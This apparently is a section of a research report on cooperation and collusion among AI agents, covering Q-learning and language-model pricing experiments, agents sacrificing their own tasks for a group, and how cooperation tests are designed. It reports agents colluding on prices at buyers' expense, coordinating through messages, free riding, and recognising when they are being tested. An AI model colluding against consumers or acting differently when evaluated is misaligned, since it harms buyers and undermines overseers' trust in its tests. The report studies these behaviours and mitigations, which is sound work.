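Calvano and colleagues' sellers were programs that used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program kept a table estimating the long-run profit from charging each of 15 prices, given the prices both sellers had charged in the previous period, for which there were 225 possible pairs. After each period, it moved the estimate for the price it had just charged toward the profit it had earned plus 0.95 times the highest estimate for the next period. The programs chose prices at random at first and experimented less over time. They could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to collude.

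After learning for hundreds of thousands of periods, the pricing programs earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit a monopolist would make. But high prices alone don't prove collusion, which economists define as requiring a scheme of reward and punishment that makes undercutting unprofitable. To test for such a scheme, the researchers forced one program to undercut its rival for a single period. The rival cut its own price in the next period, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54, and prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. The undercutting was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Programs that could not remember past prices, or that valued only immediate profit, priced almost competitively, which is strong evidence that retaliation sustained the high prices.

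These programs were independent learners, a type that learned to defect in most of the experiments described earlier. The outcome seems to depend heavily on the learning rule. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven other learning algorithms in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Of the 21 pairings that excluded the UCB algorithm, 20 ended near the competitive price, while two copies of UCB kept prices near the maximum.

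### Language models as sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 agents set prices in the same market for 300 periods. Each agent saw the last 100 periods and its own earlier notes. The researchers instructed it to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation. One version of the prompt added that the agent should avoid actions that undermine profitability, and a second added that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. Prices exceeded the competitive level under both versions. They averaged 1.69 under the second and were higher under the first, where the sellers' total profit was close to a monopolist's.

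The agents responded only mildly to each other's prices. For every 1.00 that its rival's previous price was lower, an agent charged about 0.10 less under the first version and about 0.02 less under the second. A large price cut would still have been profitable against so weak a response, so fear of a price war may have mattered more than actual punishment. To test this, Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an earlier period and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the next price by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038, so the effect depended on what the notes said and not just on their being replaced.

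In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the first version of the prompt. Prices averaged 1.79, and the sellers earned about 43% of the extra monopoly profit. Recent models, including GPT-5.2, almost always defected in CoopEval's one-shot games, so the high prices are unlikely to reflect generosity toward a rival. A selfish seller can profit from keeping prices high in a repeated market.

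Many researchers expected such collusion to break down when sellers differ. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They made agents patient or shortsighted by changing how far ahead the prompt told them to maximise profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
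| One patient, one shortsighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

However, larger groups did not always protect buyers. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Jun Yeong Lee (2026) ran markets with four sellers, where a seller could raise its profit by about 70% by undercutting three rivals that charged the monopoly price. Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 earned 79% of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing, and four copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite earned 72%. DeepSeek's model earned 24%. GPT-5 Nano earned none of it, but only because its prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away.

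Mixed markets were, on average, about as collusive as markets of identical models, so collusion did not depend on sellers being the same model. Only markets with one seller of each model were clearly less collusive. Gemini opened with the highest prices and made mixed markets more collusive, but it earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which charged a few cents less. Once a market had settled, Gemini cut its price in response to a new undercut only about one time in five. High prices can therefore persist without reliable retaliation against undercutting, at the expense of the seller that maintains them.

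Prices also depend on what sellers can see. In the winner-takes-all market of Bichler and colleagues, agents that saw every past price, including their rival's, left buyers only 15% of the surplus. Agents that saw summaries of their own results, and updated their pricing every 25 or 50 periods, left buyers 95%. When the researchers varied these features separately in a market like Calvano's, hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history each roughly halved the price rise. Information about others' past actions supports reciprocity in other dilemmas, but here it helped sellers at buyers' expense.

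Hiding rivals' prices from agents does not reliably prevent high prices. In one mixed market, an agent that couldn't see its rival's price inferred from its own sales that high prices were profitable. In the last 100 periods, it charged less than the rival about three quarters of the time and took 71% of the profits, while prices remained well above the competitive level.

Agents that can talk may collude more openly. The sellers in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used their messages to coordinate prices, although their prompts did not suggest it. Agents can also collude by dividing up a market, as those selling several products did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024).

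All these markets were simulated, but Lee cites some evidence from real ones. A 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues found that margins rose when both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

### Agents that give up their own success

A colluding seller usually expects to profit, but investigators of a July 2026 incident found agents that gave up their own task success for a group, i24NEWS reported in *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026). Sociology researcher Or Rubin of Tel Aviv University has suggested three explanations, all still hypotheses.

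One hypothesis is that models may give in to persuasion when other agents keep asking, because developers train them to be helpful and agreeable. This fits the case of an agent that at first doubted whether a sacrifice was worthwhile but made it after repeated encouragement. Researchers could test the idea by varying how often agents are asked to make sacrifices, including some that would benefit nobody. If persuasion is the cause, agents should make more sacrifices as the requests increase, even when the group gains nothing.

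Another hypothesis is that models imitate the solidarity and self-sacrifice found in human writing. This can't be a complete explanation, since all language models learn from human writing, yet some withheld information from teammates even when they would have lost nothing by sharing it. Such writing may still make models more likely to sacrifice themselves when something else prompts them to. Researchers could test this directly by training otherwise identical models with and without stories of sacrifice, then giving them the same choice.

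The remaining hypothesis is that the agents had learned from rewards for group success. Suppose five agents each receive a reward equal to the number of tasks the whole group completes. An agent that gives up its own task so that two others can finish theirs raises its own reward by 1. It may keep this habit later, when each agent is scored separately. Similarly, in the coin-dividing game described earlier, agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards kept cooperating with greedy partners that exploited them. This result makes the hypothesis plausible but doesn't show that it explains the incident. Researchers could train one copy of a model with rewards for its own results and another with rewards for its group's results, then test both on separately scored tasks. If the hypothesis is right, the second copy should make more sacrifices, especially when the group has more to gain.

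The causes may also combine, for instance if group rewards make a model more likely to agree to other agents' requests. How to prevent collusion depends on which causes are present, because a fine deters an agent that pursues its own payoff but may not deter one that accepts losses for its group.

### Does better cooperation mean better collusion?

An objection to research on cooperative AI is that it also makes agents better at colluding. The contracts that worked so well in CoopEval are an example. Suppose the two sellers above agree that whoever charges less than the other pays the other 11. If the rival charges the high price, a seller would then earn 33.7 by charging the same and 25.8 by undercutting. If the rival charges the low price, the seller would earn 22.8 with the high price and 22.3 with the low one. The contract makes the high price the better choice in both cases, just as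 such contracts make cooperation the better choice in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Communication and the ability to predict a rival's response are also useful to a cartel.

Concern for others can have the same effect if it extends only to the other players. The table shows the total gains in the two-price market.

| Prices | Sellers' total profit | Buyers' surplus | Everyone's total |
|---|---|---|---|
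| Both high | 67.5 | 32.7 | 100.2 |
| One high, one low | 48.6 | 59.0 | 107.6 |
| Both low | 44.6 | 71.5 | 116.1 |

A seller that values its rival's profit as much as its own will charge the high price whatever the rival does. If it also gives the buyers' surplus the same weight, it will charge the low price.

One reply to the objection is therefore to favour skills and motives that also help outsiders. For example, a car that merges smoothly can help the drivers behind it. But a developer has to know who the outsiders are, and the owner of a selling agent has little reason to make it care about buyers if that lowers profits, so someone else would probably have to require this.

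Another approach is to allow cooperation but design rules against the harmful kind. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested three measures on two DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers, using the prompt that had produced the highest prices for Fish and colleagues. Without them, prices rose 57% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Warning the sellers that the market was monitored reduced this to 24%, and deducting damages that grew with past overcharging reduced it to 8%. Adding a third seller that set random prices near the two-seller competitive level pushed prices below the competitive level for three sellers, though part of this effect is ordinary competition.

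These results come from seven runs per condition with one model, but other research also suggests that penalties work better than warnings. Lee describes a 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which external enforcement reduced collusion but a prohibition in the prompt did not. However, Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion.

Such rules are harder to apply in a real market. Garra could calculate damages because the demand formula gives the competitive price, but a regulator would have to estimate it. Antitrust law also generally requires an agreement, and sellers that merely react to one another's prices may never make one. Regulators can instead limit what sellers know about each other. The US Department of Justice took this approach when it targeted information sharing in its case against RealPage, a maker of rent-setting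 software. Blame is also hard to assign. In Lee's mixed markets, a rule that punished whichever seller raised prices first would often have penalised Gemini, while DeepSeek, which earned the most from the high prices, might have escaped punishment.

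## How cooperation among artificial agents is measured

Many of the experiments described so far report a cooperation rate, the share of choices in which an agent cooperates. This rate depends on the partner as well as the agent. An agent that always cooperates and one that plays tit-for-tat both score 100% with a partner that always cooperates, and their rates differ only if the partner defects.

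Models with similar average cooperation rates can behave differently. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had three reasoning models play 20-round prisoner's dilemmas against scripted partners. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in 57% of rounds, GPT-5.2 in 54% and Gemini 3 in 52%. Across the three models, cooperation averaged 91% with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. In the last round with a generous partner, Claude always cooperated, GPT-5.2 always defected, and Gemini's choice depended on the partner's reputation and facial expression.

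### Measures beyond the cooperation rate

Group return is the players' total payoff. Equality is usually measured with the Gini coefficient, which is the sum of the payoff gaps between all pairs of players, counting each pair once, divided by the number of players times the total payoff. It is 0 when everyone earns the same, and 0.5 in a two-player game when one player earns everything.

Sustainability measures how long a shared resource lasts. In the anglers' pond described earlier, a group that takes everything catches 100 fish in the first season, while a restrained group catches 50. If the test ended there, the first group would have the higher group return.

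An agent's response to defection is how much more often it cooperates after its partner cooperates than after its partner defects. Exploitability has several definitions. A simple one is how far the worst possible partner can reduce an agent's payoff below the payoff from mutual defection.

The table shows these measures, except sustainability, for three simple agents in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. The defector is a partner that always defects.

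| Measure | Always cooperates | Tit-for-tat | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with a kind partner | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Response to defection (percentage points) | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Group return with a copy | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Group return with a defector | 30 | 21 | 20 |
| Gini coefficient with a defector | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Exploitability (points) | 10 | 1 | 0 |

Among agents paired with a defector, the unconditional cooperator produces the highest group return, even though it earns nothing itself. A researcher who judged agents only by group return would therefore prefer the one that is easiest to exploit.

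### Self-play and cross-play

Researchers measure cooperation in self-play, where an agent plays with copies of itself, or in cross-play, where it plays with partners it was not trained with. Self-play is easier to arrange but can make an agent look more cooperative than it is, because copies share the same habits and none of them tries to exploit the others.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) compared selfish and prosocial agents in a version of Harvest. Both used the same learning algorithm, but the prosocial agents learned from the whole group's reward.

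| Agent | With copies | First group of unfamiliar partners | Second group of unfamiliar partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 16.3 | 16.2 | 15.9 |
| Prosocial | 65.7 | 24.5 | 13.4 |
| Acting at random | 30.0 | 10.1 | 2.3 |

The prosocial agents scored four times as much as the selfish agents in self-play, but scored less than the selfish agents with the second group of partners. The selfish agents' scores hardly changed, probably because these agents stripped the orchard regardless of who their partners were.

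### Majorities and minorities in Melting Pot

Melting Pot is a collection of simulated worlds for testing how learning agents behave with unfamiliar partners. Each test combines a world, called a substrate, with a background population of agents trained or programmed in advance. The agents under test are called residents if they are in the majority and visitors if they are in the minority. Their score is their own average reward, rescaled so that 0 matches the worst of several baseline agents and 1 matches the best.

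The conduct that scores well differs between the two roles. The table shows the points each tested agent would earn in the four-player public goods game described earlier if the background players' contributions were fixed.

| Setting | Tested agents contribute | Tested agents contribute nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Three residents, visitor contributes | 16 | 14 |
| Three residents, visitor contributes nothing | 12 | 10 |
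| One visitor, residents contribute | 16 | 22 |
| One visitor, residents contribute nothing | 4 | 10 |

Residents earn 2 points more by contributing, because most of the benefit goes to other tested agents. A visitor earns 6 points more by free riding. A test with visitors therefore rewards cooperation only if the background agents respond to what the visitor does, for example by punishing free riders.

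*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues) reports on a 2023 competition that used these worlds. Twenty-three teams took part, and the final phase tested their agents in 51 scenarios they had not seen. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analyses the results by estimating each entry's social abilities from the demands of the scenarios in which it did well or badly.

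The top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that required no prosocial ability, and some lower-scoring agents had stronger cooperative abilities. The winner used a hard-coded policy written for particular worlds. Tešić and colleagues suggest that some teams may have targeted scenarios where cooperation brought little advantage. Pairing agents with new partners is therefore not enough to test general cooperation if the teams already know the worlds.

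### The Concordia contest

The Cooperative AI Foundation helped organise a similar 2024 contest for language-model agents. The foundation considers an agent cooperatively intelligent if it can reach its own goals while making others better off, in many settings and with many kinds of partner.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest's five text-based worlds. Agents haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between villages, or played social dilemmas on a reality show. A program called the game master determined the result of each action and gave the agents their observations.

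All 25 teams had to use the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so no team could win by paying for a stronger one. They submitted only the surrounding code, which could add memory or calculations. The organisers tested the agents as both residents and visitors in 14 new scenarios, and the best agents then played one another.

The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the lowest possible score in each scenario (0) to the highest (1). Only five agents clearly beat the organisers' "rational agent" baseline. Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the abilities it seemed to require. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios where agents needed to persuade, negotiate, coordinate, follow conventions or discourage antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in persuasion.

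These results probably reflect Gemma 2 more than language models in general. The model was small even in 2024, and it sometimes produced meaningless output or lost track of its task, which lowers an agent's score regardless of its willingness to cooperate. Several participants also reported much higher scores in the development phase than in the final one, so they may have tuned their agents too closely to the practice scenarios. The ranking used Elo, the chess rating system, which can be unreliable when agents are nearly equal, but the same three agents ranked highest under every method the organisers tried.

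### Worlds with hidden rules

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) extends Clean Up and Harvest so that agents cannot know the rules in advance. Each episode draws a new map and new hidden rules, which stay the same for five trials of up to 400 steps. Agents cannot talk to one another, but each keeps notes from one trial to the next.

In OpenCleanup, agents must discover which pairs of tools remove which kinds of waste. The 16 possible pairs and seven useful effects allow about 58 million rule sets. In OpenHarvest, an apple's value and regrowth speed depend on its colour and ripeness in ways the agents must learn. A hard-coded strategy like the Melting Pot winner's would be much harder to write for these worlds.

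Guo and colleagues tested eight models in teams of five copies. In OpenCleanup, almost every model earned more in the second trial than in the first, but cleaning then became concentrated among fewer agents. They measured this concentration with an effective number of cleaners, 1/Σ*s*ᵢ², where *s*ᵢ is agent *i*'s share of the cleaning. If one agent does 60% of the cleaning and the other four do 10% each, the effective number is 2.5.

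A falling number could mean free riding or a sensible division of labour, and the total amount of cleaning helps distinguish them. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 kept total cleaning high and continued to earn well, which suggests specialisation. Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and the two GPT-6 models tested all cleaned less in later trials and earned less. One agent wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

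In OpenHarvest, every team used up all the apples before the end of the trial. This was not simply because the agents failed to learn the rules, as results for four of the models show:

| Model | Apple values learned | Apples eaten at their most valuable stage | Points per agent per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76% | 72% | 13.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 78% | 52% | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 76% | 37% | 8.9 |
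| Gemma 4 31B | 71% | 35% | 8.3 |

The models had learned similar shares of the values, but most often ate apples before they were worth the most. Waiting is risky when another agent may take the apple first.

Guo and colleagues also tested cross-play by putting five different models in one team. In OpenCleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while two of the others almost stopped. The team collected more apples than any team of copies except Claude's own, but Claude earned far less than it had among copies. In OpenHarvest, Claude stopped leaving apples to regrow, and its score fell to the level of the other models. Its restraint among copies had depended on the copies doing the same. The researchers ran only three episodes per condition in each world, so small differences between models are unreliable, but the exhaustion of every orchard is much clearer.

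### When cooperation is plainly the best choice

Agents may cooperate or defect because they misunderstand the game. De Melo and colleagues tested this with the harmony game, in which cooperating always pays more. The table gives the player's own points in their two games:

| Player's choice, partner's choice | Prisoner's dilemma | Harmony game |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 5 | 8 |
| Cooperate, defect | 2 | 7 |
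| Defect, cooperate | 7 | 7 |
| Defect, defect | 3 | 3 |

In the harmony game, a player gains 1 point by cooperating with a cooperator and 4 by cooperating with a defector, so the partner's reputation and past moves give no reason to defect. Yet Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, all without extended reasoning, cooperated only about 60% of the time on average. They had all passed a quiz on the rules of the main game.

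The models' explanations suggest that they were often copying their partner. GPT-4o called defection "likely safer" after both players had defected, although it was worth 4 points less. Claude 3.5 once claimed that defecting would guarantee it at least 7 points, when it could have earned only 3.

This makes it harder to interpret the same models' behavior in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating with generous partners and defecting against extortionate ones could reflect well-judged reciprocity or mere imitation of the partner. A model's choices therefore aren't evidence that it understands the dilemma when it cooperates or that it is greedy when it defects.

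The newer reasoning models cooperated in every round of the harmony game. With reasoning set to a minimum, they defected only once, so reasoning during play can't fully explain their cooperation. The newer and older models also differ in size and training. Each model played only one 20-round game per condition, although the 18 conditions together provide 360 choices per model.

An agent that always cooperates would get a perfect score in the harmony game without understanding anything, so researchers need to compare its play in both games. The harmony game also doesn't test whether a model can work out the long-term value of cooperating with a partner who may retaliate.

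### Auditing simulated societies

Many researchers use groups of language models to study how people behave. *The PIMMUR Principles* (Zhou et al., 2025) proposed six criteria for such simulations. The expanded version of its audit, from September 2026, covers 576 studies in 350 papers. The table shows the share of studies that met each criterion, leaving out those that reported too little to judge.

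| Criterion | Requirement | All studies | Strategic games and social dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents have backgrounds, roles or personalities | 85% | 80% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, not to summaries written by the researcher | 93% | 92% |
| Memory | Agents retain information between rounds | 84% | 87% |
| Minimal control | The prompt does not push agents toward the expected result | 47% | 46% |
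| Unawareness | No more than two of six leading models can identify the experiment | 38% | 17% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with human data | 36% | 32% |

About 91% of the studies failed at least one of the six criteria, and only 14 met them all. Researchers have begun to use the criteria when they design simulations. For example, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) includes an audit of its own simulation against them.

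Zhou and colleagues exclude studies of how groups of machines behave for their own sake. If a company will deploy five copies of one model, testing five copies is realistic, and the results need not resemble human data. Testing a model trained on text about the prisoner's dilemma is also realistic, because the deployed model will have had the same training. The high failure rate therefore casts more doubt on claims about people than on most of the findings about AI agents in this report. Leading prompts are a problem for both, because they can create the behaviour the researcher is looking for.

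### Recognition of textbook games

Zhou and colleagues showed six leading models the instructions from each study and asked what it was testing. The models answered correctly in 65% of cases overall, and in about 91% of cases involving public goods games and shared resources. In an earlier check of 39 papers, older models answered correctly 51% of the time, so the problem of models recognizing what a study tests may grow as they improve.

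In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), pairs of agents earned points for choosing the same word and lost points otherwise, and whole populations settled on one word without central direction. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may have been reproducing published results, and that the outcome alone can't rule this out. When they asked 14 models about the setup, most identified a coordination game and the advantage of repeating a successful choice, and many predicted that the players would converge.

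*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), by the original researchers, points out that all the words were equally good, so knowing the game wouldn't tell an agent which one would win. The models also assumed they were playing with a single partner and, when asked, recommended sticking with the first successful word. If every pair had done this, the population would have remained divided. Small groups of committed agents could also overturn an established word, which wouldn't happen if the agents were following a memorised script.

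The reply is convincing about how a particular word spreads, but social dilemmas are more exposed to the criticism because they have a well-known best move. Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that prior knowledge may spoil experiments with the ultimatum game, a standard bargaining game. In informal tests, most models' answers cited the existing literature as the basis for their choices. Still, according to the reply, models in the prisoner's dilemma don't play like typical people or like perfectly rational players, so they can't simply be repeating one textbook answer.

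Zhou and colleagues measured how recognising the theory being tested affects models' behaviour in an experiment on friendship and enmity. The share of groups that fitted the theory fell from 61% with the original prompts, which made the theory obvious, to 34% with a redesign in which agents had to infer relationships from conversation. The researchers attribute this drop largely to the models no longer recognising the theory. None of these studies measured how recognition affects cooperation in a social dilemma.

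### Wording and role instructions

In the persona experiment described earlier, rewording a prompt lowered a model's cooperation by 75 percentage points. A study that uses a single prompt therefore can't show whether its result depends on the agents' situation or on the prompt's wording.

Role instructions can determine the result more directly. In one experiment that Zhou and colleagues repeated, a prompt told agents to show confirmation bias before they decided whether to believe fake news. Removing that instruction lowered the share of believers from 56% to 33%. The researchers then paraphrased both prompts to check whether the change in wording alone explained the drop. The difference was still 16 percentage points, down from 23.

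Instructions can affect how much agents cooperate in social dilemmas. A stated selfish goal cut some models' contributions to almost nothing. Guo and colleagues created the cooperators and defectors for their Schelling diagrams by telling agents whether to care about the group, so the diagrams show what each role earns but not which role the model would adopt without that instruction.

It is less clear how common such steering is. Zhou and colleagues had six models judge the prompts. Together the models found steering in 51% of cases, but the rates for individual models ranged from 27% to 72%. Their agreement with human judges was only moderate, partly because they often flagged personality descriptions that the human experts considered necessary.

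### Payoffs without consequences

De Melo and colleagues gave the models the same instructions as the people in an earlier study, including the chance to win a $30 lottery. The lottery had real consequences only for the people, so it is unclear whether a model would cooperate as much if it had something to lose.

The closest evidence on how real stakes affect agents comes from experiments on group identity. Agents' typical preference for their own group fell from about 6 points to about 2 when they could keep the points for themselves, but the points had no value outside the prompt. Researchers could instead let agents compete for something that affects a real task, such as limited computing time.

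### Suspicion of being tested

A model may recognise a prisoner's dilemma without suspecting that it is being tested, or the reverse. In the friendship experiment, agents sometimes cited the theory by name while deciding how to treat one another, but this doesn't show whether they thought someone was evaluating them. Asking a model what an experiment is about may draw its attention to something it would have overlooked while playing.

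These studies therefore do not measure how suspicion of being evaluated affects cooperation. Researchers could measure this by placing the same dilemma inside an ordinary work task, telling only some of the agents that it is an evaluation, and comparing their choices.

Hiding the purpose of a test becomes harder as models learn more. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the labels helps, because a model can still recognise the structure of the game. They suggest inventing new games. Zhou and colleagues suggest using models trained only on historical text that predates the experiments. Such models could help separate recall from other causes of a model's choices, but they wouldn't show how a current model behaves.

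### Designing a sound test

A sound test would begin by checking that the agent understands the game. It could use a prisoner's dilemma and a harmony game, each with three wordings and three goal settings (no goal, the agent's own payoff or the group's payoff). The partners should include one that always cooperates, one that always defects, one that reciprocates and one that extorts. This makes 72 conditions, and running each ten times would take 720 games per model. De Melo and colleagues ran 702 games for each of their older models, so a test of this size is practical.

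The next stage would be cross-play in worlds whose rules the developers can't know in advance, with the tested agent in the majority in some runs and in the minority in others. Some background agents must punish free riding, since the tested agent could otherwise score well by exploiting everyone else. The results should include the agent's own return, the group's return, the Gini coefficient and how long any shared resource lasts. Researchers should publish the prompts and the background agents, because a score means little unless readers know which agents the tested agent played.

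Researchers would have to vary names, records and group labels separately to find out whether agents' knowledge of who is who affects cooperation. They could first give agents lasting names without records, then add the records, and finally shuffle the labels while keeping the names and records fixed. Each version needs enough independent runs to reveal rare failures. If an agent has a 5% chance of causing a collapse in each run, three runs will show no collapse 86% of the time, and researchers would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.
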